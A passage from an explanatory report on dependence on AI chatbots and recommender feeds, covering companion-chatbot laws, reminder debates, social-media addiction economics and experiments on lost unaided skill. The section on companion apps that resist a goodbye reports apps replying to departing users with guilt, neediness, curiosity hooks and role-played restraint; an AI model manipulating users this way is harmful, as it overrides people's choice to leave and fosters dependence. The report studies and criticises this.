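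A company also has to know a risk before it can disclose it. Doctors can tell patients to expect dependence on benzodiazepines, but nobody can give chatbot users a comparable forecast, because published estimates of dependent or problematic use range from 5% to 33% and come from studies that asked different questions. An honest notice would tell users that an unknown share of people find it hard to stop using the chatbot.

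### The duties applied to an AI product

The table gives examples of what NICE's duties might look like if AI companies had them.

| Duty | With a medicine | With an AI product |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | The prescriber offers other options, including no drug at all | A companion app tells a lonely new user about local groups and counselling; a writing assistant offers to comment on a draft instead of producing one |
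| Known risk | The prescriber explains that dependence is expected and that stopping may be hard | Before the first conversation, the app describes what some long-term users go through when they lose it, and what happens if the company changes or closes it |
| Early signs | The patient runs out early, asks for more or finds that the medicine has stopped working | The user deletes the app and reinstalls it the same day, or can't finish routine work during an outage |
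| Review | Doctor and patient meet regularly to weigh benefit against harm | Every few months, the user sees a summary of their use and decides whether to continue, cut down or stop |
| Gradual exit | Doctor and patient agree a stepwise reduction and adjust it if symptoms become intolerable | The user sets a falling limit, takes their files with them and practises working alone; a service that is closing gives months of notice |

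The analogy has serious weaknesses. NICE can accept dependence on these medicines because regulators licensed them on evidence that they work. Companion apps reach the public without passing any such test. If an app does little for someone, they have little benefit to weigh against the dependence, even if they were warned about it.

NG215 also relies on a prescriber who knows the patient and can refuse. NICE tells prescribers not to supply a medicine they believe is against the patient's interests. An app has nobody in that role, and the company that would have to run the reviews earns more when people keep using it. Medicines sold without a prescription may be a closer match for apps. UK pharmacies sell codeine painkillers in small packs, with a warning that they can cause addiction and are for three days' use only. The small pack size also protects customers who don't read the warning.

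Dose is also harder to measure for a chatbot than for a drug. A prescriber can count milligrams, but minutes of chatbot use are a poor substitute because an hour of fixing spreadsheets has little in common with an hour of romantic role-play. A user who simply reduces total time could cut the useful hours instead of the harmful ones. A translator who fears losing her skill might do better to translate every fifth page unaided, then every third.

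Consent to a medicine covers a fixed substance, but a chatbot can change after the user has consented to it. Someone who signed up for a reserved assistant in March may be talking to a much more affectionate one by June because of automatic updates. A company could ask for consent again after any change that a reasonable user would care about. If it asked often, though, people would soon dismiss the notices without reading them, as they do with cookie banners.

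NG215 is also written for adults, but many chatbot users are children. According to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, 64% of American teenagers use chatbots and 28% do so almost daily. Teenagers are still developing the parts of the brain that help with impulse control. A 14-year-old can understand a warning and still struggle to act on it, so limits on the product itself are likely to protect her better.

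Even for adults, if disclosure were the only requirement, a company could print a notice and keep pressing people to stay. The prescribing view rules this out because prescribers must also look for the lowest effective dose. By the same standard, an AI company with two designs that help equally well would have to choose the one people can leave more easily.

### What companion-chatbot laws require

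JCOTS reports that by the end of July 2026, 16 US states had passed chatbot laws and Congress had passed none. Several states modelled their bills on California's SB 243, signed in October 2025 and in effect since January 2026. New York's law took effect in November 2025, and China's interim measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The table sorts their main provisions under NICE's five duties.

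| Duty | California | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | Crisis services, for users who express suicidal thoughts | Crisis services, for users who express suicidal thoughts | Encouragement to seek help, for users in extreme distress |
| Known risk | A notice that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | None on dependence | Providers must be able to warn of over-dependence |
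| Early signs | Suicidal thoughts only | Suicidal thoughts only | A prominent warning when a provider detects excessive dependence |
| Review | For known minors, a reminder every three hours to take a break | For everyone, a notice every three hours that the companion isn't human | For everyone, a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use |
| Exit | None | None | The service must stop when the user asks, and users must get notice of a closure |

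The California Legislature's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), does not contain the word "dependence". An earlier draft came closer to the prescribing view. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use it more. It would also have required the three-hour reminders for all users. The enacted version has neither provision, but it lets anyone injured by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In New York, only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

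China's measures do name emotional dependence, and they treat it more strictly than NICE does. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that providers must not design services to replace real social interaction or induce addiction. Article 8 also forbids providers from catering excessively to users in a way that induces dependence.

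Sources differ on whether Article 8 forbids inducing dependence by itself. In Latham & Watkins' wording, the clause forbids catering excessively to users, inducing dependence or addiction, "and" damaging their real relationships. The full Japanese translation, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), reads the same way. On this reading, a provider that makes a user dependent without harming the user's friendships or marriage has not broken the clause. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* has "or" instead, which would make inducing dependence enough.

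Regulators will find dependence hard to detect. Large providers must file safety assessments covering eight areas, including how many people use the service and for how long, but Just Security points out that dependence isn't one of them. Fines reach only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), though the authorities can also order a service to stop.

The Chinese rollout also broke the prescribing view's firmest rule, which is not to withdraw a product abruptly from people who depend on it. NICE gives doctors the same advice about benzodiazepines. The Chinese measures did not ban companions for adults, but they left it unclear what counts as sustained emotional interaction. Doubao and Qwen, the country's two most popular AI apps, responded by closing the personas that users had built, on ten days' notice. Some users had talked to theirs daily for two years and reacted with grief or anger. The law required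 notice but did not specify how much, so a rule against dependence led companies to withdraw the product abruptly from dependent people.

All three laws apply only to AI services that can provide companionship or continuing emotional interaction. California exempts bots used only for productivity, and China exempts work assistants and educational services that involve no sustained emotional interaction. Ines, the tax adviser who keeps an assistant open all day, would get no protection from either law, even if an outage badly disrupted her work. JCOTS argues against such exemptions because a general-purpose chatbot can become a confidant too.

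Operators may face more duties. Laws in Oregon and Washington take effect on 1 January 2027 and, according to Just Security, restrict reward loops and messages that simulate abandonment, but only for minors. A Virginia bill would have required operators to identify users who were becoming emotionally dependent and to reduce the risk, but legislators sent it to the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) for study. The commission's policy options include break reminders every two hours and a usage summary after each session, but no duty to detect dependence.

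### Whether reminders work

New York's notice must state that the user is not communicating with a human, according to the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025). It must appear at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and then at least every three hours. BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025) quotes the lawmaker Alex Bores on the reasoning. He said that people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it as human, and that an interruption can disrupt a growing attachment.

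Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and media, dispute this in an opinion paper from February 2026. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they point to several studies in which people in relationships with chatbots knew they were talking to a chatbot and became attached anyway. Knowing this may even contribute to the attachment. People confide in a chatbot partly because it won't judge them or gossip, and people tend to grow closer to those they confide in.

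They also worry that reminding isolated people that their companion isn't real could make them feel lonelier. In the worst case, they argue, it might encourage thoughts of suicide as a way to join the chatbot, a wish one young person expressed in their last message before they died. They would keep reminders, but want researchers to find out when to send them and when to hold them back.

Neither side has tested its claim in a trial of the reminders these laws require. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo have the better evidence about what users already know, but it doesn't show how often reminders upset users. Michigan State University (2026), where Campos-Castillo works, says the pair want research on how reminders affect the formation of emotional dependence.

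The case of the man with five virtual lovers shows how little such a notice might do. He spent two hours a day with them, too little to trigger a three-hour reminder. New York's opening notice would have told him once a day something he already knew, since he had designed them himself. By the *Montgomery* test, he needed to be told that people in his position can lose sleep, fall behind at work and find it hard to stop.

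Reminders to take a break differ from "not human" notices because they show people how long they have been talking and give them a moment to decide whether to go on. They could work even if the notices fail, but they need their own trials. The American laws currently rely most on periodic reminders, which nobody has shown to reduce dependence. Of NICE's duties, gradual exit has the best evidence, although that evidence concerns drugs, and none of the three laws requires it.

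### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Free exit is easier to test than most of these duties, because people often tell an AI companion that they are leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) searched three sets of chatbot conversations for phrases such as "goodbye" and "gtg". Between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained one, and the share rose above half in some of the longest. A goodbye clearly signals that the user wants to leave, and the app can respond to it.

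To see how apps use that chance, the team tested six popular ones. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye. They repeated this 200 times per app, and two people classified the replies. Five of the apps tried to hold the user back in 374 of 1,000 replies, or 37.4%:

| App | Replies classed as manipulative |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
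| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other tactics included claiming to be hurt, hinting at something the user would miss, and role-playing physical restraint. A friend might say some of the milder replies, such as "You're leaving already?", without meaning to manipulate. A stricter definition of manipulation would therefore give a lower figure.

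Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no replies that pressured users to stay, which shows that a companion app can work without them. The study doesn't show that the other companies planned such replies. De Freitas and colleagues infer from the short conversations that the behaviour is built into the apps by default, but a model could also have learned it from fiction and dialogue in its training data. The origin matters little for a duty of free exit, because the company can test for these replies and remove them in either case.

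The team then ran an experiment with 1,161 American adults to measure how the replies affect people. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, then sent a farewell the researchers had supplied. Jessie answered with either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. Participants could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average further messages | Average further seconds |
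|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| "I exist solely for you" and a plea to stay | 0.93 | 42 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| Complaint that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 55 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| One more thing to say before the user goes | 3.60 | 98 |

All five replies kept people longer than the plain goodbye, and enjoyment did not explain the difference. The reply that promised one more thing kept people by making them curious. People also sent extra messages out of anger, often short ones telling Jessie off. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, 75% of participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. One reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough".

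The reply delayed people who were trying to leave, which a duty of free exit should prevent. But even the most effective reply added less than a minute and a half to a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, after a goodbye that participants had been paid to send. The experiment cannot show whether hundreds of such replies over a year would make someone dependent. Testing that would take a trial in which some users of a real app got plain goodbyes for months and others did not.

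Companies have some reason to drop these tactics anyway. In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative farewells made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it. Needy and coercive replies drew the strongest reactions. The curiosity hook, which kept people longest, is neither, so customers may tolerate the most effective tactic even if they punish companies for cruder ones.

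Regulators could treat it the same way. A ban on simulated abandonment, like those coming in Oregon and Washington, would plainly cover "I exist solely for you" when the user is a minor, but it might not cover a promise of one more thing. China's Article 19 is broader and requires the provider to stop the service promptly once a user asks to leave, without obstructing them by continuing the interaction. JCOTS proposes a similar rule for all users in Virginia that would also forbid making an account harder to delete than to keep. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, recommends that designers let conversations end naturally and avoid implying that the AI has needs for the user to meet.

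A person who can end a conversation may still be unable to give up the app. On the prescribing view, users should also get help with that, but the laws offer little. China's measures let users copy and delete their chat history, so a departing user can keep a record of the relationship or move working notes elsewhere. The measures don't require providers to help users cut down in stages, or to keep an old version available in the meantime.

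## Dependence as use beyond what people would choose, and the evidence from recommender feeds

Suppose a nurse decides on Sunday to watch half an hour of short videos a night, then averages 75 minutes. She watches 45 minutes a night more than she chose in advance, a gap that behavioural economists call a self-control problem. She may have this problem even if she has no disorder and the company warned her about everything. On this view, dependence harms people when it pushes their use beyond what they would choose, so a heavy user who is happy with her evenings has suffered no harm.

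Most of the evidence comes from social media, where researchers can measure time spent and many users say they want to cut down. *Digital addiction*, a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), places social media and smartphones among the activities for which people most often report self-control problems.

### Liking and wanting

The neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed in 1993 that people can come to crave a drug more without enjoying it more. Their theory separates liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again.

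Some of the best evidence comes from rats, which lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, stopped seeking food and would have starved without tube feeding. When researchers put sugar in their mouths, they licked their lips as usual. Boosting dopamine made rats work harder for sugar without any sign that they enjoyed it more. Robinson and Berridge argue that repeated drug use makes the wanting system overreact to the drug and to anything associated with it, sometimes for years after withdrawal has ended.

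The theory could explain why someone opens a video app at every buzz of the phone, scrolls for 40 minutes and calls it dull, but so could boredom or the hope that the next video will be better. The evidence on drugs may also not apply to videos, because drugs act on the brain more directly. The theory is still a reason to ask people about enjoyment and urges separately, as researchers did in a trial of relationship-seeking AI (described in the section on emotional dependence).

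### From rational addiction to self-control problems

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy explained addiction without assuming any mistake by the addict. In their model, past use raises present demand, and people take this into account. A person might start smoking after weighing the pleasure against a habit that will be expensive to keep up. One testable prediction is that smokers who learn that the price will rise next year will start cutting down now, because a weaker habit will make it easier to smoke less later.

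Later economists kept the idea of habit formation but dropped the assumption that people stick to their plans. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) defines addiction as habit formation combined with a self-control problem. This definition is much wider than a clinician's because it doesn't require serious harm. The nurse would count as somewhat addicted, and so would someone who watched for five minutes longer than they intended, provided that watching today made them want to watch more tomorrow.

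### The habit-stock equation

The model represents habit as a stock that use builds up and time wears away:

sₜ₊₁ = ρ(sₜ + xₜ)

Here xₜ is use in the current period, sₜ is the stock left by earlier use, and ρ (rho) is the share of their sum that carries over to the next period. λ (lambda) is the extra use that each unit of stock produces. Allcott and colleagues estimated ρ at 0.299 and λ at 1.15, using three-week periods.

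Suppose a payment leads someone to cut their use by 56 minutes a day for three weeks, after which they can do as they like. The table shows the changes from their usual level of use.

| Three-week period | Change in habit stock | Change in minutes of use per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1: payment in force | 0 | −56 |
| 2: no payment | 0.299 × (0 − 56) = −16.7 | 1.15 × −16.7 = −19.2 |
| 3: no payment | 0.299 × (−16.7 − 19.2) = −10.7 | 1.15 × −10.7 = −12.3 |

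Once the payment stops, the reduction shrinks by about a third every three weeks. The next figure would be about 8 minutes.

The real participants cut their use by 56, 19 and 12 minutes. The close match does not independently support the equation, because the researchers chose ρ and λ to fit those three results.

### How a bonus reveals habit

Allcott and colleagues ran their experiment in the spring and summer of 2020 with about 2,000 American adults who had Android phones. An app recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which averaged 153 minutes a day at the start. The team then tested two treatments, assigning each at random and independently of the other.

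A quarter of participants got a bonus for using the six apps less over three weeks. It paid $50 for every hour they cut from their daily average, up to $150, which works out to about $2.50 for each hour not spent on the apps. Their use fell by 39% compared with the control group. They were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less in the fourth to sixth weeks after the bonus ended, which would not have happened if they had only been responding to the money.

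This persistence suggests a habit, but the researchers can't say what kind. Participants might have lost the urge to check their phones, or their online friendships might have lapsed while they were away.

The experiment also tested Becker and Murphy's prediction, because participants learned about the bonus three weeks before it began. Fully forward-looking users would have cut their use by 16 minutes a day in advance to make the bonus easier to earn. Participants cut theirs by about 2 minutes a day in the second half of the waiting period, too little to distinguish from zero. Yet they correctly predicted that the bonus would have a lasting effect, which shows that they understood the habit but took little account of it when deciding what to do that day.

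### How self-set limits reveal a self-control problem

The other treatment let 60% of participants set daily time limits on their apps. A new limit took effect the next day, and most people could not override it immediately. Someone with no self-control problem has little use for such a tool, because she can watch less tomorrow without it if she wants to.

Many participants wanted the feature for limiting their smartphone use. In the last weeks of the experiment, 78% still had limits strict enough to have restricted their original use, and on average people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. Access to limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants with access also scored lower on a smartphone addiction questionnaire than those without it.

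To estimate how much use self-control problems cause, the researchers started with the 24.3 minutes a day by which limits reduced use in the first three weeks. They assumed that the limits had completely removed the self-control problem, which probably makes the estimate too low. Then they added the effect of habit. In the long run, each minute of daily use builds enough habit to produce another 0.49 minutes, so removing 24.3 minutes eventually removes 24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49), or about 48 minutes a day, which is 31% of the original 153.

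The extra 24 minutes are the model's estimate, and the experiment gives some reason to doubt it. If habit worked as the equation describes, the effect of the limits should have grown as people's habits weakened. Instead, it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the final week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this tension and suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the limits. Unlike the observed 16%, the 31% depends on a process that did not show up over 12 weeks.

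Both figures are shares of time, not shares of users who are addicted. By the model's estimate, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 26% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. At the start of the study, 42% said they used their phones the right amount. The participants were volunteers studied at the beginning of the pandemic, though weighting the sample to look more like the American population made the estimate larger.

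### Overuse and dependence are different quantities

*Digital Addiction* models the harm of losing something because of past use, but despite its title, it does not measure dependence in this sense. Its model includes a term, φs, for the direct effect of past use on wellbeing, where φ (phi) can be positive or negative. When use falls to zero, every other term involving the app disappears and only φs remains. If φ is negative, a person who loses the app is worse off than if they had never had it, which is dependence. If φ is positive, past use has left them something of value, such as friends they met online.

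The experiment could not estimate φ. It gives good evidence that using the apps leads people to use them more later, and that people use them more than they plan to, but it doesn't show whether losing the apps would hurt them.

A person can also have a high level of one quantity and a low level of the other. Ines, the tax adviser who works with an assistant open all day, may use it exactly as much as she intends and still be unable to finish a tax return when it fails. In that case she has no self-control problem but is highly dependent. A man who watches football clips for an hour longer than he planned every night has a self-control problem, but he might forget about the clips within a day if the app shut down.

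### What the feed itself contributes

The six apps include web browsers and private messages, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of recommender feeds. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) comes closer to doing so. It reports an experiment during the 2020 American election that gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of an algorithmically ranked one. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. Ranking therefore increases use, but it could do so by finding posts that people are glad to see or posts they can't resist.

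One way to tell these apart is to ask people what they came for. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 606 American YouTube users and found that about half were trying to change how they used the site or planned to within a month. Only about a third of their goals were to watch less, while about half were to watch different things, such as more educational videos and fewer comedy clips. A measure based on minutes would miss someone who planned to watch an hour of programming lessons but watched an hour of prank videos instead.

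The team then built an app that showed YouTube videos in three versions, and 46 people used each for a week. One version opened on recommendations, another opened on a search box, and the third let people switch between the two. Although recommendations were always a tap away in the third version, it gave people a greater sense of control and satisfaction, and what they watched matched their goals better. Some liked to search for what they needed first and browse afterwards. The trial was small and everyone in it already wanted to change, so it shows what might help people with a self-control problem but is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

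### Whether people feel better without the apps

If people use social media more than they want to, using it less should improve their lives by their own account. In the bonus experiment, an index of wellbeing rose slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better. Changes in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were too small to distinguish from chance.

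*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger pair of trials that asked users to give up a platform altogether. About 35,000 people took part before the 2020 election. Randomly chosen users deactivated Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, while the control groups did so for only the first week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations among those who left Facebook for six weeks and by 0.041 among those who left Instagram. An improvement of 0.060 would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

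So the average user felt a little better after six weeks away, and any distress at losing the platform did not outweigh the benefits. This small average could combine large gains for some people with losses for others. The exploratory results suggest that the effect did vary, since people over 35 accounted for most of it on Facebook and women under 25 for most of it on Instagram. The section on losing access covers an experiment in which people gave up AI rather than feeds.

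### Users who would prefer a platform not to exist

Someone who quits a platform while their friends stay misses what those friends do there. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2025) measured how much this matters by asking American college students to put a price on leaving TikTok or Instagram, with real money depending on their answers.

In the 2023 working paper by Bursztyn and colleagues, students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks, and $47 to give up Instagram, if everyone else stayed. Economists would normally take these amounts as the least the apps were worth to them. But the average user was willing to pay $28 to have other students leave TikTok along with them, and $10 for Instagram. The researchers call this a product market trap, in which large shares of active users would prefer the platform not to exist but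 stay because being the only one off it is worse.

This is a serious problem for any measure based on individual choice. A student might plan an hour of TikTok a day, watch exactly an hour and refuse $50 to stop. By such measures, she would have no self-control problem and would benefit greatly from the app, yet she might still pay for everyone, including herself, to leave it. Trials in which scattered individuals give up a platform have a similar limitation, because they can't be used to measure how people would feel if their friends left as well.

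Exclusion also complicates tests of dependence. A student who feels miserable after losing TikTok may have adapted to it, or she may be missing the jokes everyone else is sharing. A student who never joined misses those jokes too, so that part of the distress doesn't come from past use and isn't dependence. Researchers could separate the two by removing the app from some individuals and from some whole friendship groups. Distress that appeared only in students who lost the app while their friends kept it would point to exclusion. A private companion app should cause little exclusion, but an AI assistant could cause a lot in an office where managers set deadlines on the assumption that everyone uses one.

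### What courts and regulators have decided

No court or regulator has adopted the economists' measure, but several have taken up the idea that design can weaken a user's control. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that a judge upheld the verdict in June. Both companies have appealed the verdict and the $6 million award, according to 1290 WJNO's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). The verdict concerns one person, so it doesn't establish how often these designs harm users.

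The European Union's Digital Services Act works differently. Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Regulators therefore don't have to prove that a feed injured a particular user. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, has applied them to TikTok's design twice in 2026:

| Date | Preliminary finding | Changes the Commission wants |
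|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok did not properly assess or reduce the risks of infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations | Disable infinite scroll over time, add effective screen-time breaks and adapt the recommender |
| 6 November | TikTok did not properly assess or reduce the risk that its "For You" feed leads people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos, for example about sadness or body image | Give more weight to users' explicit preferences, stop relying on viewing time and make controls easier to find |

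The February findings are close to the self-control view. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) argues that constant new content puts users on "autopilot" and can reduce their self-control. It also faults TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spend on the app at night and how often people open it. A company can easily count those signs, but can't use them to distinguish a teenager who wants to stop from one who is happily messaging friends.

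The Commission also considers TikTok's screen-time tools ineffective because users can easily dismiss them. The evidence mostly supports this. The limits that reduced use by 22 minutes a day were harder to override than the ones built into phones, and Lukoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which stricter tools reduced screen time more. They add that people often get frustrated with tools that have no override and stop using them.

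The November findings go further because they concern how the feed chooses videos. Officials called them the EU's first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports the changes the Commission wants and TikTok's reply that the findings are "fundamentally inaccurate". As of November 2026, the Commission had accused TikTok of breaking the law through its design but had not made a final decision. TikTok can still contest the findings before that decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its annual revenue. Facebook and Instagram are at the same stage, after preliminary findings in July against their use of autoplay and infinite scroll (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU*).

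### Whether plans are more authentic than behaviour

When the Commission asks TikTok to give explicit preferences more weight than viewing time, it assumes that what people say they want is a better guide than what they do. Critics of behavioural economics reject that assumption. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) accuse economists of imagining a rational person inside each of us whose true wishes psychology distorts. On their argument, the nurse's plan on Sunday to spend half an hour is no better guide to what she really wants than her enjoyment on Tuesday. Her plan might reflect guilt, or an idea of how respectable people spend their evenings.

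Some results from the limits experiment support the critics. Participants set limits that would have cut their original use by an average of 53 minutes a day across all apps, but use of the six main apps fell by only 22 minutes, mainly because people postponed the limits when they reached them. Some were no doubt giving in to temptation, but others may have had a good reason, such as a sister who had just posted pictures of her new baby. The surveys had also encouraged people to set limits that matched their stated ideals. Before the experiment, only 5% had used an app to limit their phone use, which is hard to explain if so many people badly wanted to be stopped.

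However, participants did more than state an ideal. They gave up money for the limits and kept them for weeks after the surveys had stopped prompting them. If the original plans had expressed only guilt, many people would probably have dropped the limits once they felt the drawbacks. People with access to limits also became more likely to say that their phones made their lives better. Both treatments improved a combined index of survey results two to three times as much among people who had scored high for addiction or for wanting to cut down as among others. Participants' later judgement agreed with their earlier one, although their behaviour in between did not.

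That reply supports a stricter test, but not surveys that simply ask people whether they use an app too much. The test would count use as excessive only if a person chose a limit in advance, gave something up to keep it and still approved of the limit afterwards. The nurse could then change her mind without her use being counted as excessive, but the test would miss people who have given up trying to cut down.

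This measure would also miss people whose plans the product has already changed. After two years with a companion app, a man might calmly decide to spend every evening with it, and then do so. Researchers could compare his plans with the ones he made before he downloaded the app, but a difference wouldn't prove harm, since people also change their plans when they discover something they love.

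## Dependence as the loss of what people can do unaided

On the capability view, an AI system harms people when using it leaves them less able to think, decide or manage without it. For example, a trainee accountant might use an AI assistant as much as she planned to, enjoy it, and after two years still be unable to reconcile a set of accounts without it. She has no disorder or self-control problem, but on this view the assistant has harmed her if she would otherwise have learned to do the work. People harmed in this way may not have noticed, and might deny it if asked.

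### Measuring unaided performance

To measure this, researchers let one group use an AI system for a while and keep a comparable group from using it. Then they take the system away and give both groups the same test:

effect on capability = unaided performance after AI use − unaided performance of comparable people who never had it

A negative result means AI use left people less capable than they would have been without it, and a positive one means they learned something from it.

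It is easier to compare how well the same people work with and without the system. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, calls this difference the tool-removal cost and warns that it measures neither skill loss nor dependence, since any useful tool has a large one. For the translator in the first section, the tool-removal cost is 30 minutes a page, but her past use accounts for only 10 of those minutes. The other 20 are the time the system saves her compared with never having adopted it.

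The result also depends on what the comparison group does. Trattner gives a hypothetical example in which people learn to check whether claims are true. When later tested without AI, those who practised with an AI system get 70% right, those who practised alone also get 70%, and those who didn't practise get 60%. AI use has no effect compared with practising alone, but adds 10 points compared with not practising. A student who would otherwise have done her own homework should be compared with people who practised alone, and someone who wouldn't have studied at all should be compared with people who didn't practise.

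A low score without AI can have several causes, which call for different remedies:

- People can lose a skill they once had (deskilling). Detecting this requires a test from before they used AI, and practice may bring the skill back.
- They can fail to acquire a skill because the system did the work they would have learned from. Their own scores never fall, so only a comparison group reveals the problem, and they need teaching.
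- They can give up sooner. They still have the skill but stop trying, and a good enough reason to try might be all they need.

### Three experiments on solving problems alone

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. They checked both whether people scored lower and whether they gave up.

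In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, the AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model the solutions, so participants could get one just by typing "answer?". Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

| Experiment | People analysed | Share of final problems solved: AI group v. control | Share skipped: AI group v. control |
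|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 0.57 v. 0.74 | 0.20 v. 0.11 |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 0.71 v. 0.77 | 0.10 v. 0.07 (not significant) |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 0.76 v. 0.89 | 0.08 v. 0.01 |

The researchers acknowledge a flaw in the first experiment. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could pass this check by copying answers. This check and a simple attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The AI group therefore probably kept more people who were bad at fractions. If the excluded people were added back with a score of zero on the final problems, the averages would be about 0.55 with AI and 0.54 without. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that the flaw could explain the whole gap.

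The second experiment fixed this by giving all 667 participants three easy problems before anyone had AI, and using those problems to decide whom to exclude. The exclusion rates were then almost equal, at 11.7% and 12.9%. The control group also got a sidebar of solutions they had already seen, which was removed when the other group lost the AI. The gap in solve rates shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 but remained statistically significant, while the difference in skip rates was not significant.

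In the third experiment, 201 people answered reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance exam. One group did five questions with AI and the other did five without it, and then both did three without AI. On those three, the group that had used AI solved fewer and skipped more, and both differences were significant.

These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, which is too short for anyone to forget how to subtract fractions. The AI group had probably missed useful practice, stopped trying as hard, or both. In each experiment, the increase in skipping was about half as large as the fall in problems solved. Even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, the rest of the fall came from wrong answers.

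Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner: working alone may feel slow after a run of instant answers, and people who rarely work alone may not find out what they can manage. The experiments did not test either explanation. They also can't show whether the effect lasts until the next day, because participants did the final problems straight after the AI was removed. Participants also had little reason to persist, compared with a tax adviser who has a client waiting.

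### Answer-seekers and hint-seekers

At the end of the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used the assistant. The 61% who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. This difference suggests that asking for hints might protect people's skills, but does not prove it.

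But participants chose how to use the assistant, and people who ask for hints may be more motivated or better at maths. The groups did not differ significantly on the pretest, but three one-step problems are a poor test of who will struggle with harder ones. The 37 people who had AI but reported not using it solved 89% of the final problems, well above the control group, although both groups had worked without AI. The assistant can't have caused that difference, so people's choices about using it must partly reflect ability or motivation they already had.

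To find out whether the way people use AI matters, researchers have to vary it at random. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) did so in *Designing Against Deskilling* with 704 British adults, who practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-problem test alone. The AI assistant offered guidance and gave a complete answer only when asked. Some participants also got a short message after each problem describing how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. Others earned fewer points for a correct answer the more help they had asked for.

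| Group | Share of test problems solved |
|---|---|
| No AI | 0.65 |
| AI only | 0.62 |
| AI with feedback | 0.67 |
| AI with points for effort | 0.58 |
| AI with both | 0.64 |

AI access alone did not significantly lower scores. The uncertainty is wide enough to include a drop as large as the one in Liu and colleagues' second fractions experiment, so the two studies don't contradict each other. They also differed in ways that could matter: fewer than 40% of the AI-only group in the British study ever asked for a complete answer, and that study's participants knew that a test without AI was coming.

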